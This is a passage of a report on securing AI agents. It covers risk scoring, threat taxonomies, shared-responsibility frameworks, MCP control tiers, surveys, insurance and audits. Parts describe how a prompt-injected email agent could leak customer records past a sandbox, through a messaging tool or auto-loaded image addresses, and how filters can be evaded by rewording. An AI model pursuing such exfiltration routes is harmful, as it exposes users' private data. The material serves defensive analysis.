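The a values are the likelihoods of the routes for manipulating the model, and the b values are those for getting the data out. With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the risk score is L times the impact. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of losing customer records as high, which gives these results:

| Controls | Best route to manipulate the model | Best route to get data out | Risk |
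|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and checks on links in replies | High | Low | 3 |

The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, a sealed environment that stops them from sending data over the internet, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still send email. The agent can also put data into the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically, much as in EchoLeak. A layer-by-layer review might correctly record the sandbox as a working control for the infrastructure layer, but the risk of losing customer records would still be rated 9.

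This is probably the clearest example of tracing a whole attack to find a boundary gap. Frameworks can still help with this task. Van hamme and colleagues tell analysts to consult the OWASP, MITRE, NIST, Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco catalogues when they look for possible attack routes. In its own investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) matched the agent's behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of attacks and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A control at such a point could block several routes at once.

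The MATRA method can also find harm that involves no attacker. If the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, it might omit the "unpaid" condition and cancel every booking older than 90 days. Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6, or at 3 if the agent can only read the database. The 6 may be too high, because they use a high impact for this scenario but rate accidental damage to the database as moderate in one table. Their matrix gives 4 for a moderate likelihood and a moderate impact.

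The ratings come from expert judgement about one imagined deployment. Van hamme and colleagues did not carry out the attacks or have a second team review the same system layer by layer. They acknowledge that their formula may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and that analysts can miss routes that they don't know about and the catalogues don't list.

### How often threats cross boundaries

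A few examples can't show how common such routes are. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families. For each family, it lists the parts of the system affected, the boundaries through which the threat enters or spreads, the security property the threat violates, and the types of agent system on which researchers have tested it. A boundary here is a point where information or authority passes between parties, such as an agent and a tool.

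Baek and colleagues don't report how many threats cross several boundaries, but at least 11 of the 32 families are labelled with two or more. The share of attacks that cross several boundaries may differ because, as they explain, the labels summarise a whole family and need not occur together in one attack. Prompt injection, for example, has labels for people, tools and the wider environment because hostile text can come from any of them.

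The count could also be too low. "Cross-tool exploitation" means combining legitimate tools to do something that no single tool would permit, which is close to the definition of a boundary gap. But its family has only one label, for the boundary between agents and tools or services. Token theft and the abuse of delegated credentials, which describe the Drift case well, are in another family with a single label. The taxonomy therefore supports the general point that threats can spread between components, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

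Published tests are biased towards single-agent systems and often leave out defences. Of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail, 16 used systems with a single agent, and only seven tested a defence. The researchers included only studies that had released code, data or other materials, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

### Selective reporting and hindsight

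Even the number of victims in the Drift case is uncertain. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying he knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. SC Media reported that the attack had affected more than 700, but The Hacker News (2025) counted only 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. The companies that publish detailed accounts may have better logs or more customers to reassure than the others.

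Public reports also leave out facts that would help identify a gap. When Salesloft published its first findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. The accounts of EchoLeak and Drift don't trace any failure to a crosswalk or an outdated mapping. However, such reports describe systems rather than compliance spreadsheets, so they would rarely mention mapping or version gaps. The absence of these gaps from the reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Attacks that a control stopped may never be reported.

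Hindsight creates the opposite problem, because someone who knows the outcome can fit almost any failure into one of the five types. The Drift theft could count as a boundary gap because it crossed several companies, as an ownership gap because nobody seems to have watched the connection, or as an omission gap if no adopted framework mentioned chatbot tokens by name. A better test would compare Drift customers that lost data with similar customers that didn't, and check which had limited the addresses Drift could log in from.

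## Who is responsible for each control

The public accounts of the Drift theft don't record whether Salesloft, Salesforce or their customers had agreed who would monitor the connection between Drift and Salesforce. A company can settle such questions before an attack by writing down who is responsible for each control. Cloud providers have published general divisions of responsibility for years, and several organisations have now adapted them to AI.

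### Shared responsibility in the cloud

A shared responsibility model divides security tasks between a cloud provider and its customer. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains the usual version. A company that runs its own data centre is responsible for everything in it. If it rents only computing infrastructure, the provider secures the building, the machines and the physical network, while the company is responsible for the operating system, applications and data. If it rents a platform for building applications, the provider also takes on the operating system. With finished software such as Microsoft 365, the provider manages everything except data, devices, accounts and identities, which are always the customer's responsibility.

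The company with the email agent rents its mail system and customer database as finished software. The agent logs in to both with an account, so the company has to withdraw the agent's permission to export the customer list. Responsibility for a hostile email is less clear. The mail provider runs the system that delivered it, but the email is part of the data that the company is supposed to protect.

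### Adding models, agents and tools

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model, the application layer connects it to users and data, and the usage layer covers staff behaviour, accounts and policies. Whoever performs a task generally has to secure it. Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for autonomous agents.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, names more parties. It distinguishes being responsible for a task, which means doing the work, from being accountable for it, which means answering for the result. The parties in its main tables match the email agent roughly as follows:

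| Party | In the example | Some of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The firm that trained the language model | Test the model and publish its known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | The firm that runs the model | Keep customers' systems apart |
| Agentic provider | The supplier of the software that plans steps and calls tools | Provide sandboxing and permission systems |
| Application developer | The company's IT department | Check inputs, filter outputs and limit access |
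| End user or organisation | The company as a whole | Classify data and decide what the agent may reach |

CoSAI illustrates this with a prompt injection that makes a chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks, and the platform provider for containing the damage. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and preparing for incidents. This division would help investigators after a leak because the firms would find it harder to blame one another.

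The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* describes how the matrix divides ownership of individual controls among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", which run platforms that connect models to a company's systems.

### Where the published models disagree

CoSAI and Microsoft differ on content filtering, which blocks harmful text on its way into or out of a model. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for filtering and the organisation using the system responsible for carrying it out. Microsoft puts the main filter in the platform layer. The difference is small if one firm supplies both the model and the platform. But if the example company rents one firm's model through another firm's cloud service, it would hold the first firm answerable for filtering under CoSAI's table and the second firm under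 Microsoft's.

The two filters may not be equivalent either. Microsoft's filter is meant to catch attempts to break a model's rules, while CoSAI lists guardrails and input validation separately, under the application developer. A company that matches the two entries by name could have a mapping gap as well as an ownership gap.

They also assign responsibility for tools differently. CoSAI gives the agentic provider primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and gives the application developer a supporting role. Microsoft's arrangement for its agent-building software is nearly the opposite. *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development* (Liberty, 2026) summarises Microsoft's guidance as leaving input checks, tool configuration and secure data flows to the application developer. If the example company built its agent with Microsoft's software but took its list of duties from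 CoSAI, it might expect Microsoft to perform a check that Microsoft's guidance assigns to the company. Either document alone would give the check an owner, so the gap comes from combining them.

CoSAI's tables have no column for the outside firms that run tool servers. They make the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, so the company's side of each connection has an owner. But no row covers those firms' duties, such as warning customers before changing a tool's description. For such threats, CoSAI refers readers to its separate paper on MCP security and recommends checking the assignments against that paper.

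CoSAI's central principle is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", but it makes an exception for agents that work with little supervision. CoSAI grades agents' autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2 a person approves the agent's plans, and at level 3 a person actively monitors the agent. The application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour at both levels. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review results afterwards, the developer shares that accountability with the agentic provider.

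Suppose the sales department stops approving changes of address because approval takes too long. The agent moves from level 2 to level 4, which makes its software supplier jointly accountable under CoSAI's scheme, even though the supplier's contract hasn't changed and the supplier may not know about the move. CoSAI recommends reviewing an agent's level every quarter, but only for agents already at level 3 or above, so the company might not notice the move either. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework sets no penalties and that contracts and the law must set them.

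### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these duties binding. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and market it or put it into use under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their work. For high-risk systems, the main division is:

- **Provider:** manages risks, writes technical documentation, builds in logging and human oversight, and achieves suitable accuracy and cybersecurity.
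- **Deployer:** follows the provider's instructions, assigns oversight to competent people, monitors the system, reports serious incidents and keeps its logs for at least six months.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with most of the firms that supply its tools and components. These agreements could cover the changes to tool descriptions that CoSAI's tables leave out.

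In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Other duties already apply. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that build on their models. Since August 2026, providers of systems that deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

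The email agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company will have to assign most duties in its contracts. If the company built the agent itself, it is both provider and deployer, and the Act doesn't divide the work between its IT and sales departments. Customers may hold the deployer responsible whatever its contracts say. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

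### Server, gateway or protocol

A contract can assign a control to a firm that has no technical means of providing it. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, therefore start from where a control can work. They take OWASP's MCP Top 10, a list of risks specific to the Model Context Protocol, and assign each item to one of three tiers:

- The server tier covers what the developer of a tool server can fix in its code.
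- The gateway tier covers infrastructure that sits between servers and can observe several at once.
- The protocol tier covers problems that would require a change to MCP itself.

In the email agent example, the outside firms would handle the server tier, and the company would normally have to set up any gateway.

Krakauer and Schaad rate their confidence in the available controls with four questions:

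1. **Testability:** Can a unit test, a small automated check of a piece of code, prove that the control works? If not, skip to question 3.
2. **Bypass:** Can anyone get around the control without exploiting a bug? If not, confidence is high.
3. **Boundary:** Does the control work predictably on threats that pass through the server, but fail against those that start outside its scope? If so, confidence is medium.
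4. **Circumvention:** Can an attacker defeat the control with encoding, disguise, new wording or the model's unpredictability? If so, confidence is low.

The full results are:

| OWASP item | Tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP01: Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Server | High |
| MCP02: Privilege escalation via scope creep | Server | High |
| MCP03: Tool poisoning | Protocol | Low |
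| MCP04: Software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering | Server | Medium |
| MCP05: Command injection and execution | Server | Medium |
| MCP06: Intent flow subversion | Protocol | Low |
| MCP07: Insufficient authentication and authorization | Server | High |
| MCP08: Lack of audit and telemetry | Gateway | Medium |
| MCP09: Shadow MCP servers | Gateway | Medium |
| MCP10: Context injection and over-sharing | Protocol | Low |

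MCP06, intent flow subversion, covers the hostile email. Suppose the mail firm's tool server removes suspicious instructions from messages before passing them to the agent. A developer can test this filter against known attacks, so it narrowly passes question 1. An attacker can get past it by rewording the instructions, without exploiting a bug, which leads to question 3. The answer to that question is no, because the filter can fail even on text that passes through the server. For question 4, rewording or disguising the instructions can defeat the filter, and confidence is low.

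The questions give a confidence level but don't fully determine the tier. MCP04 and MCP08 both end at medium, yet Krakauer and Schaad assign MCP04 to the server because its remaining threat comes in from outside, and MCP08 to the gateway because its remaining threat spreads outward across several servers. This is a reasonable further judgement, but another analyst might make it differently. They say that the results don't depend on who applies the method, but they don't report having a second person try it.

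The scheme also leaves out the agent's own software, because Krakauer and Schaad wrote it for server developers. Even for a risk marked "protocol", a company can act without waiting for a new version of MCP. For example, it can stop its agent from sending mail to unknown addresses, or block a tool whose description has changed since approval. The first measure limits the damage from MCP06, and the second catches some forms of MCP03.

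### The file-transfer server

Krakauer and Schaad checked their assignments against an MCP server for a commercial file-transfer product. Two high-confidence controls worked as expected. The server rejected expired login tokens, and the file-transfer software limited each user's access before the login process began.

The developers had more trouble with the other tiers. They tried wrapping outside content in unique tags to mark it as untrusted, but MCP has no way to carry or recognise such a boundary. Similar tags were among the defences that worked fairly well in the chatbot study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, probably because those researchers controlled the application that assembled the model's context, while a server developer has to rely on someone else's application to respect the tags.

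The developers also considered hiding sensitive fields from the model, but left this out of the finished product because it would have been less useful with the fields hidden. Since this was a choice about features, it is weaker evidence for a technical limit.

The file-transfer product had no gateway controls specific to MCP, and left them to each customer's discretion. Krakauer and Schaad see this as confirmation that the server developer isn't responsible for the gateway. But this arrangement can also create an ownership gap if a customer buys a server from a security-conscious vendor and assumes that the vendor is watching for unauthorised servers. The study doesn't examine whether customers had added their own controls.

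The evidence comes from only one product, and the study relied on a participant observer, someone involved in the work being studied. To reduce bias, Krakauer and Schaad fixed their questions in advance and reported failures. They didn't measure how often attacks succeed, so "high" and "low" confidence don't correspond to known success rates.

### A risk with three owners

Krakauer and Schaad also compared OWASP's MCP Top 10 with STRIDE, an older checklist of six types of threat, and found that the Top 10 has no entry for denial of service. An attacker could cause a denial of service by filling the model's context with long tool descriptions and responses, which would run up costs and leave less room for real work. A company that relied only on the MCP list would have an omission gap here, but OWASP's list for language-model applications covers much of the risk under "unbounded consumption".

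They then applied their questions to three controls for this missing risk, with different results. A limit on the number of requests to one server belongs to the server tier, with high confidence. Monitoring the combined load from several servers belongs to the gateway, with medium confidence. A budget for how much context each server may fill would need a change to the protocol, so confidence is low.

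If the example company's risk register lists only one name beside "denial of service", two missing controls could go unnoticed. The mail firm might correctly limit requests to its server while nobody watches the combined total from the mail and database servers. Listing an owner for each control would reveal the gaps.

### Ownership inside a company

When the company is responsible for a control, one of its teams still has to carry it out. Salahuddin and colleagues list the lack of a responsible unit as a cause of failure in government bodies, but there is little direct evidence of how common this is. Recent surveys mostly measure whether security chiefs can see their AI systems.

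Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* found that 92% of organisations lack full visibility into their "AI identities", a term that covers agents, assistants built into other software, and applications based on language models. The figure comes from a survey by the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders of 235 security chiefs, IT chiefs and other senior security staff at American and British companies with at least 5,000 employees.

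Saviynt sells software for managing identities, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The report doesn't include the wording of the question behind the 92%. "Full" visibility is a demanding standard, because a company that missed one assistant in one department would fail it. The stated margin of error of 6.4 percentage points covers only random variation, not bias in the choice of respondents or questions.

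Another result shows how the presentation can exaggerate a problem. Saviynt reports that 86% of security leaders "lack or don't enforce" access policies for AI identities. The full answers were:

| Does the company have a formal policy for AI identities and their access? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, comprehensive and enforced | 14% |
| Yes, but partial or limited | 36% |
| No, still being drafted | 32% |
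| No, and not planned | 10% |
| Don't know | 8% |

The 86% includes everyone except the first group. Half the respondents had at least a partial policy, and 42% said they had none.

Other surveys also find widespread problems, but their figures vary. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security chiefs and executives, and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access and what they were authorised to do. Okta's respondents were probably more confident than Saviynt's, because a figure as low as 8% is unlikely to be reported as "fewer than half". Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities. Okta and Oasis Security, the Alliance's survey partner, both sell identity software.

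None of these figures shows who owns AI security. A sales manager might check the permissions of the sales department's agent every week without the security chief knowing the agent exists. A company might also have a complete list of its agents with no owner listed for any of them. The surveys do suggest that many security teams couldn't confirm who is responsible for each agent, since they don't know about all of the agents. A more direct survey would separately ask the security, IT and sales departments of the same company who checks a particular agent's permissions, and count how often their answers conflict.

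### Which losses insurers accept

A company may assume that its insurance will pay if a control fails. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy, such as cyber insurance, and six sets of AI exclusions. This gave 1,430 combinations:

| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share |
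|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent: neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% |
| Expressly excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

The last group is large partly because many combinations make little sense, such as a deepfake policy paired with a model that slowly becomes less accurate. Of the combinations where there was a position, 52.7% were covered. Leung and colleagues call this an upper limit because they worked from public material and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. The contract itself might cover less.

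Several AI insurance products cover prompt injection, false output and leaks of sensitive information. None expressly covers staff use of unapproved AI tools, and some exclude it. Attacks that run up a company's AI bill have four "silent" ratings and no express cover. OWASP's MCP list also omits this risk, so companies have good reason to set their own spending limits.

Leung and colleagues also rated the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The email agent has all three. No insurer expressly covers or excludes the combination, although several cover the prompt injection attacks that exploit it. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance, for instance by stopping the agent from writing to outside addresses.

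If a policy is silent on AI losses, the deploying company may learn whether it is insured only after a loss. A theft like the one through Drift could count at once as a cyber incident, an AI agent failure and an event that a general liability policy excludes. Several insurers might then dispute who should pay, much as suppliers dispute whose control failed. Leung and colleagues advise companies to have older policies reworded to state clearly whether they cover AI losses. Even clear cover isn't a control, because it doesn't stop the agent from leaking customer records.

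### When overlapping duties help

CoSAI wants one accountable party for each activity to prevent overlaps, but several parties can usefully work on the same risk. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends layered protection for agents, and Krakauer and Schaad consider it worthwhile for a server to filter text even though an attacker might disguise it. For example, the mail provider can filter hostile emails, the model provider can train the model to resist instructions in them, and the company can limit what the agent can do. CoSAI's tables allow for this by giving most activities several supporting parties.

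Overlap becomes dangerous when each party does less because it expects the others to catch problems, as the guards do in Sagan's account of nuclear security. Making one party accountable makes this less likely if that party checks that the others are doing their share.

Accountability for each component may still not be enough. In CoSAI's chatbot example, four parties are each responsible for one part of the defence, and personal data could leak through a combination that none of them had tested. The example company could make one manager accountable for ensuring that no customer records leave through the agent without authorisation. She would need the authority to withdraw the agent's permissions, and contracts that require the outside firms to tell her when they change a tool or stop filtering, but she wouldn't need to run the mail filter herself.

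## What audits and older multi-standard compliance show

A control can have a named owner who never does the work. Auditors look for this, and several in the United States have recently examined how government bodies secure and manage their AI systems. They mostly found that agencies had not applied existing rules, a problem another framework wouldn't solve. Older security standards have a longer record, including cases where organisations had to follow several at once.

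### Audits of government AI programmes

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, counted 94 AI-related requirements for US agencies in laws, executive orders and guidance. One of the main documents is a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which requires agencies to list their AI uses every year, update their policies, and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely decides who receives a public service.

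The Department of Agriculture's inspector general compared the department's AI systems with these and older rules. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational:

| What the inspectors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate, for all 82 uses | 73 had none |
| Security records for the nine authorised uses | Two lacked required documents |
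| Seven requirements from the OMB memorandum | The department missed three |
| High-impact reviews, for a sample of eight uses | Staff had not done or not documented them |

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks before anyone uses it. The department has required one for every IT system since 2014, so a gap in AI guidance doesn't explain the 73 missing authorisations. USDA OIG blames the department for putting AI adoption ahead of security. A missing authorisation means that no official had confirmed the system's controls, though the system may still have had them.

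One part of this result does look like a gap between two sets of rules. The department kept a list of AI uses to satisfy the AI rules and a separate register of systems to satisfy the security rules. The 73 uses were on the AI list but missing from the security register, so comparing the two could have revealed them. The department is now exploring a way to flag AI systems in the register. The AI list may also be incomplete, because the department relies on staff to report their own uses once a year.

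The score of three missed requirements is slightly harsh, because the inspectors finished their fieldwork in March and one of the three, on minimum practices for high-impact AI, wasn't due until 3 April 2026. But other agencies struggled with the same deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a handful of the 28 agencies the outlet asked were still working on the requirements after it passed.

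The tax inspector general reviewed five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that only one had documents describing how staff had tested it, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS managers said staff had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the procedures. If so, the IRS may have had working controls, but an outsider can't tell an undocumented check from one that nobody made, and the next employee to take over the system may not know to repeat it.

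The Defense Department's problem was closer to an ownership gap. It reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, and one office has had the job of overseeing their responsible use since 2022. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that office had filled three of its ten authorised positions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department, recommends that officials define roles in the forum meant to settle such issues, and how often it meets. The Energy Department's inspector general also called for clearer lines of authority over AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's account of that department's management challenges.

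GAO's *Privacy Risks Associated with AI* found a different kind of fault, in the OMB guidance itself. It compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and concluded that the guidance didn't fully address all of them. An agency could follow the guidance fully and still have no direction on some of these risks. This would be an omission gap only if the agency's other frameworks didn't cover them either, which GAO's comparison doesn't show.

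Most of the failures in these reports are failures to apply rules, probably in part because an auditor who starts from a list of requirements can find the ones an agency has missed but is unlikely to notice a risk that the list leaves out. None of these audits compared two AI security frameworks as they operate together. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has announced an *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which cites the AI RMF among the federal requirements, so it may provide more evidence about how agencies use that framework.

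### Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001

Much less is public about companies certified against ISO/IEC 42001. Companies usually publish their certificates, but the auditors' detailed findings normally stay private. Outsiders therefore can't easily learn which requirements companies fail most often, or how many serious faults an auditor found before issuing a certificate.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, explored the standard with an invented company, Meridian Robotics, which runs a fleet of mobile robots. They split the standard's main clauses into 159 questions, each about one duty, and wrote a set of company documents to answer them from. For each question, an assessor first decided whether Meridian met the duty. The assessor then scored the practice behind it from 0 to 4 on five points:

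- **Traceability:** is there evidence for the practice?
- **Operationalisation:** do staff carry it out consistently?
- **Monitoring:** does someone check it?
- **Improvement:** does the company correct and develop it?
- **Cross-layer integration:** does the company coordinate it across the layers of the system, from sensors to human supervisors?

Meridian met 143 of the 159 duties, or 89.9%. Surve and colleagues then averaged the last three scores for each of the 143 and rated the assurance as high if the average was at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 (34.3%) reached that level. Other reasonable thresholds and ways of combining the scores gave shares between 22.4% and 46.2%. Across all the questions, traceability had the highest average score (2.78) and cross-layer integration the lowest (1.65).

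Meridian, for example, has a well-tested emergency stop for its robots and monitors its safety performance closely, but it left the fleet's communication network out of the scope of its management system. That network carries commands and stop messages to the robots. An auditor could find every procedure within the scope in good order even if nobody had checked whether an intruder could block a stop message.

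The form of the standard allows a company to meet each duty separately without testing how the layers work together. In Meridian's case, 127 of the 159 questions concerned the management system as a whole, and only 32 concerned a particular technical or human layer. A company can answer most of the 127 with policies, meeting minutes and records.

Surve and colleagues wrote the evidence, designed the scoring and set the thresholds, so their percentages don't measure how common the problem is. A low integration score means there was little evidence of coordination, not that any control failed. Meridian probably wouldn't hold a certificate, because the assessment also found seven major nonconformities, which a company normally has to correct before it can be certified.

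Surve and colleagues also applied the method to an October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. The injury happened in the physical layer, but they traced the weaknesses to sensing, decision-making, human supervision and management. A review of the brakes and steering alone would have missed all four. They could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and 50 of those answers were failures, as one would expect from reports about an accident.

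### What 148 issues in three older standards reveal

Meridian's weaknesses lay in how the company met the standard, but sometimes the standard itself is at fault. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three US security standards, for tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing else. They recorded every passage that could leave such an organisation insecure, then dropped any they couldn't all agree on.

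They were left with 148 issues. Four experts who worked with the standards then judged 49 of these, weighted towards the most serious. An issue was "confirmed" if the expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" if it could occur elsewhere:

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Experts' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax data) | 309 | 81 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
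| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 79 | 21 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

Stevens and colleagues call the grid standard the strongest of the three. It has the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about 27 issues per 100 controls, close to the tax standard's 26, while the payment-card standard has about 5. The comparison is rough, since one control can have several issues.

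Many of the issues resemble the AI framework gaps described earlier. The payment-card standard's safeguards applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so an intruder could take over a neglected computer next to that part and move across. The standards body has since told the researchers that the next version fixes this. None of the 21 problem passages in the grid standard specified who had to act. The grid regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations and named confusion over who owned which tasks as a main cause.

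Forty of the tax standard's 81 issues were in one section, which the IRS had copied from an edition of SP 800-53 that NIST had since updated twice. One outdated rule made staff change their passwords at fixed intervals. An organisation might have been safer without it, because frequent changes encourage people to write their passwords down near their desks.

Stevens and colleagues examined each standard in isolation, as did the 2025 audit of AI documents that adapted their method. Their count therefore can't show whether a second standard would fill the gaps in the first. The experts' comments are some evidence that it would. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine issues, and said he rated them as less likely because other standards in the same family protect the wider system. Two New York City officials confirmed most of the tax issues, but said the city had extra rules that reduced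 many of the risks. For instance, a board reviews every request to install software, which the tax standard doesn't require.

This supports combining standards, although the evidence comes from three people. The approach also depends on someone noticing what is missing. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisations add their own measures to fill actual or perceived gaps in compliance programmes. The grid expert, however, had audited some facilities that did only what the standard required.

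### Four agencies with different rules for the same states

U.S. states receive sensitive data from several federal agencies, each of which sets its own security rules. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) compared the rules of four: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the FBI, the IRS and the Social Security Administration. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the specific parameters, such as the number of failed logins allowed before a user is locked out, conflicted with those of the other agencies.

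A state can comply with some conflicting rules by following the stricter one. If one agency allows three failed logins and another allows five, locking users out after three satisfies both. This works whenever the rules differ only in strictness. If one rule requires regular password changes and another forbids them, the state would have to get an exemption or keep the two systems apart.

The larger burden seems to be staff time. State security chiefs told GAO that the differing requirements took extra time and money, and could detract from security. Several agencies asked for the same documents, according to HSToday, and none of the four had a policy for coordinating its assessments with the others. Officials said they weren't comfortable relying solely on another agency's assessment. The agencies spent about $45 million assessing states over three fiscal years, not including what the states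 spent answering the questions.

The agencies had a case for some of the differences. Nextgov's *Auditors Call on OMB to Ensure Agencies Coordinate on State Cybersecurity Requirements* (2020) reports that each considered its own parameters necessary but that GAO saw room for more coordination. Only the IRS continued to disagree. GAO's only evidence that the differences harmed security was what state officials said. A security engineer who spends a week sending the same access logs to four auditors has less time to read them, but GAO didn't trace any breach to this.

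### SolarWinds and the scope of a certificate

SolarWinds, an American software company, is a familiar example in arguments about certification. Intruders had entered its network by late 2019. They placed malware on the servers that built Orion, a program customers used to monitor their networks. Each time the servers built Orion, the malware swapped in an altered file, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the result as a genuine update. As many as 18,000 customers installed affected versions before the security firm FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020.

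Critics of certification point out that SolarWinds had ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations while the build system for its Orion software was compromised. An ISO certificate covers only the sites and activities it names. A SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls, covers only the service it describes. Customers mostly ran Orion on their own machines, so a SOC 2 report on one of SolarWinds' hosted services would not normally have covered the servers that built Orion.

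The case is therefore weak evidence that either standard's controls fail, but better evidence that customers can read too much into a certificate. The company with the email agent could make the same mistake with the firms that run its tool servers. A firm might have a valid certificate that covers its data centre but not the team that writes and updates the tool server. The company should ask for the scope statement and check whether it includes that team.

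### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

A single case can't show whether certification helps. Stevens and colleagues mention that auditors certified the retailer Target against the payment-card standard in September 2013, two months before a huge breach. We would also need to know how many other certified retailers had no breach.

Some statistics look very favourable. The British government has said that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The difficulty is that careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that careful firms have a 2% chance of a breach each year and careless firms 10%, and that certification itself does nothing. If 80% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the yearly breach rates are:

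certified: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

uncertified: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

Certified firms would have 57% fewer breaches even if the certificate had no effect. The 92% figure is large enough that some of it may well be a real benefit, especially since the scheme requires measures such as firewalls and prompt updates. But the figure alone can't show how much of the difference, if any, the certificate caused.

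Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with the best-known privacy seal of the time were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The issuer checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A stricter competing seal did somewhat better. Because the study covered website privacy seals, its result is stronger evidence about lax certifiers than about security standards.

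The research most relevant to layering is about hospitals. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Adding more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more in hospitals with the characteristics of "substantive" adopters, which build new technology into their daily routines, than in those with the characteristics of "symbolic" adopters, which adopt it largely for appearances. They inferred the type from features such as a hospital's size and age, without observing the routines directly, but the finding fits the distinction between paper coverage and operating coverage.

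Neither these studies nor the British figure compares organisations that follow several standards with similar ones that follow only one. A fair test would take firms that had to adopt a second standard for an outside reason, such as a new law, and compare how their number of breaches changed with how it changed at firms the law didn't affect.

### How far the older experience applies to AI

The scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like the payment-card standard's network boundary, may leave out the system that matters. A company could certify the team that builds its sales forecasts but not the email agent, and a customer who saw the certificate might assume it covered both.

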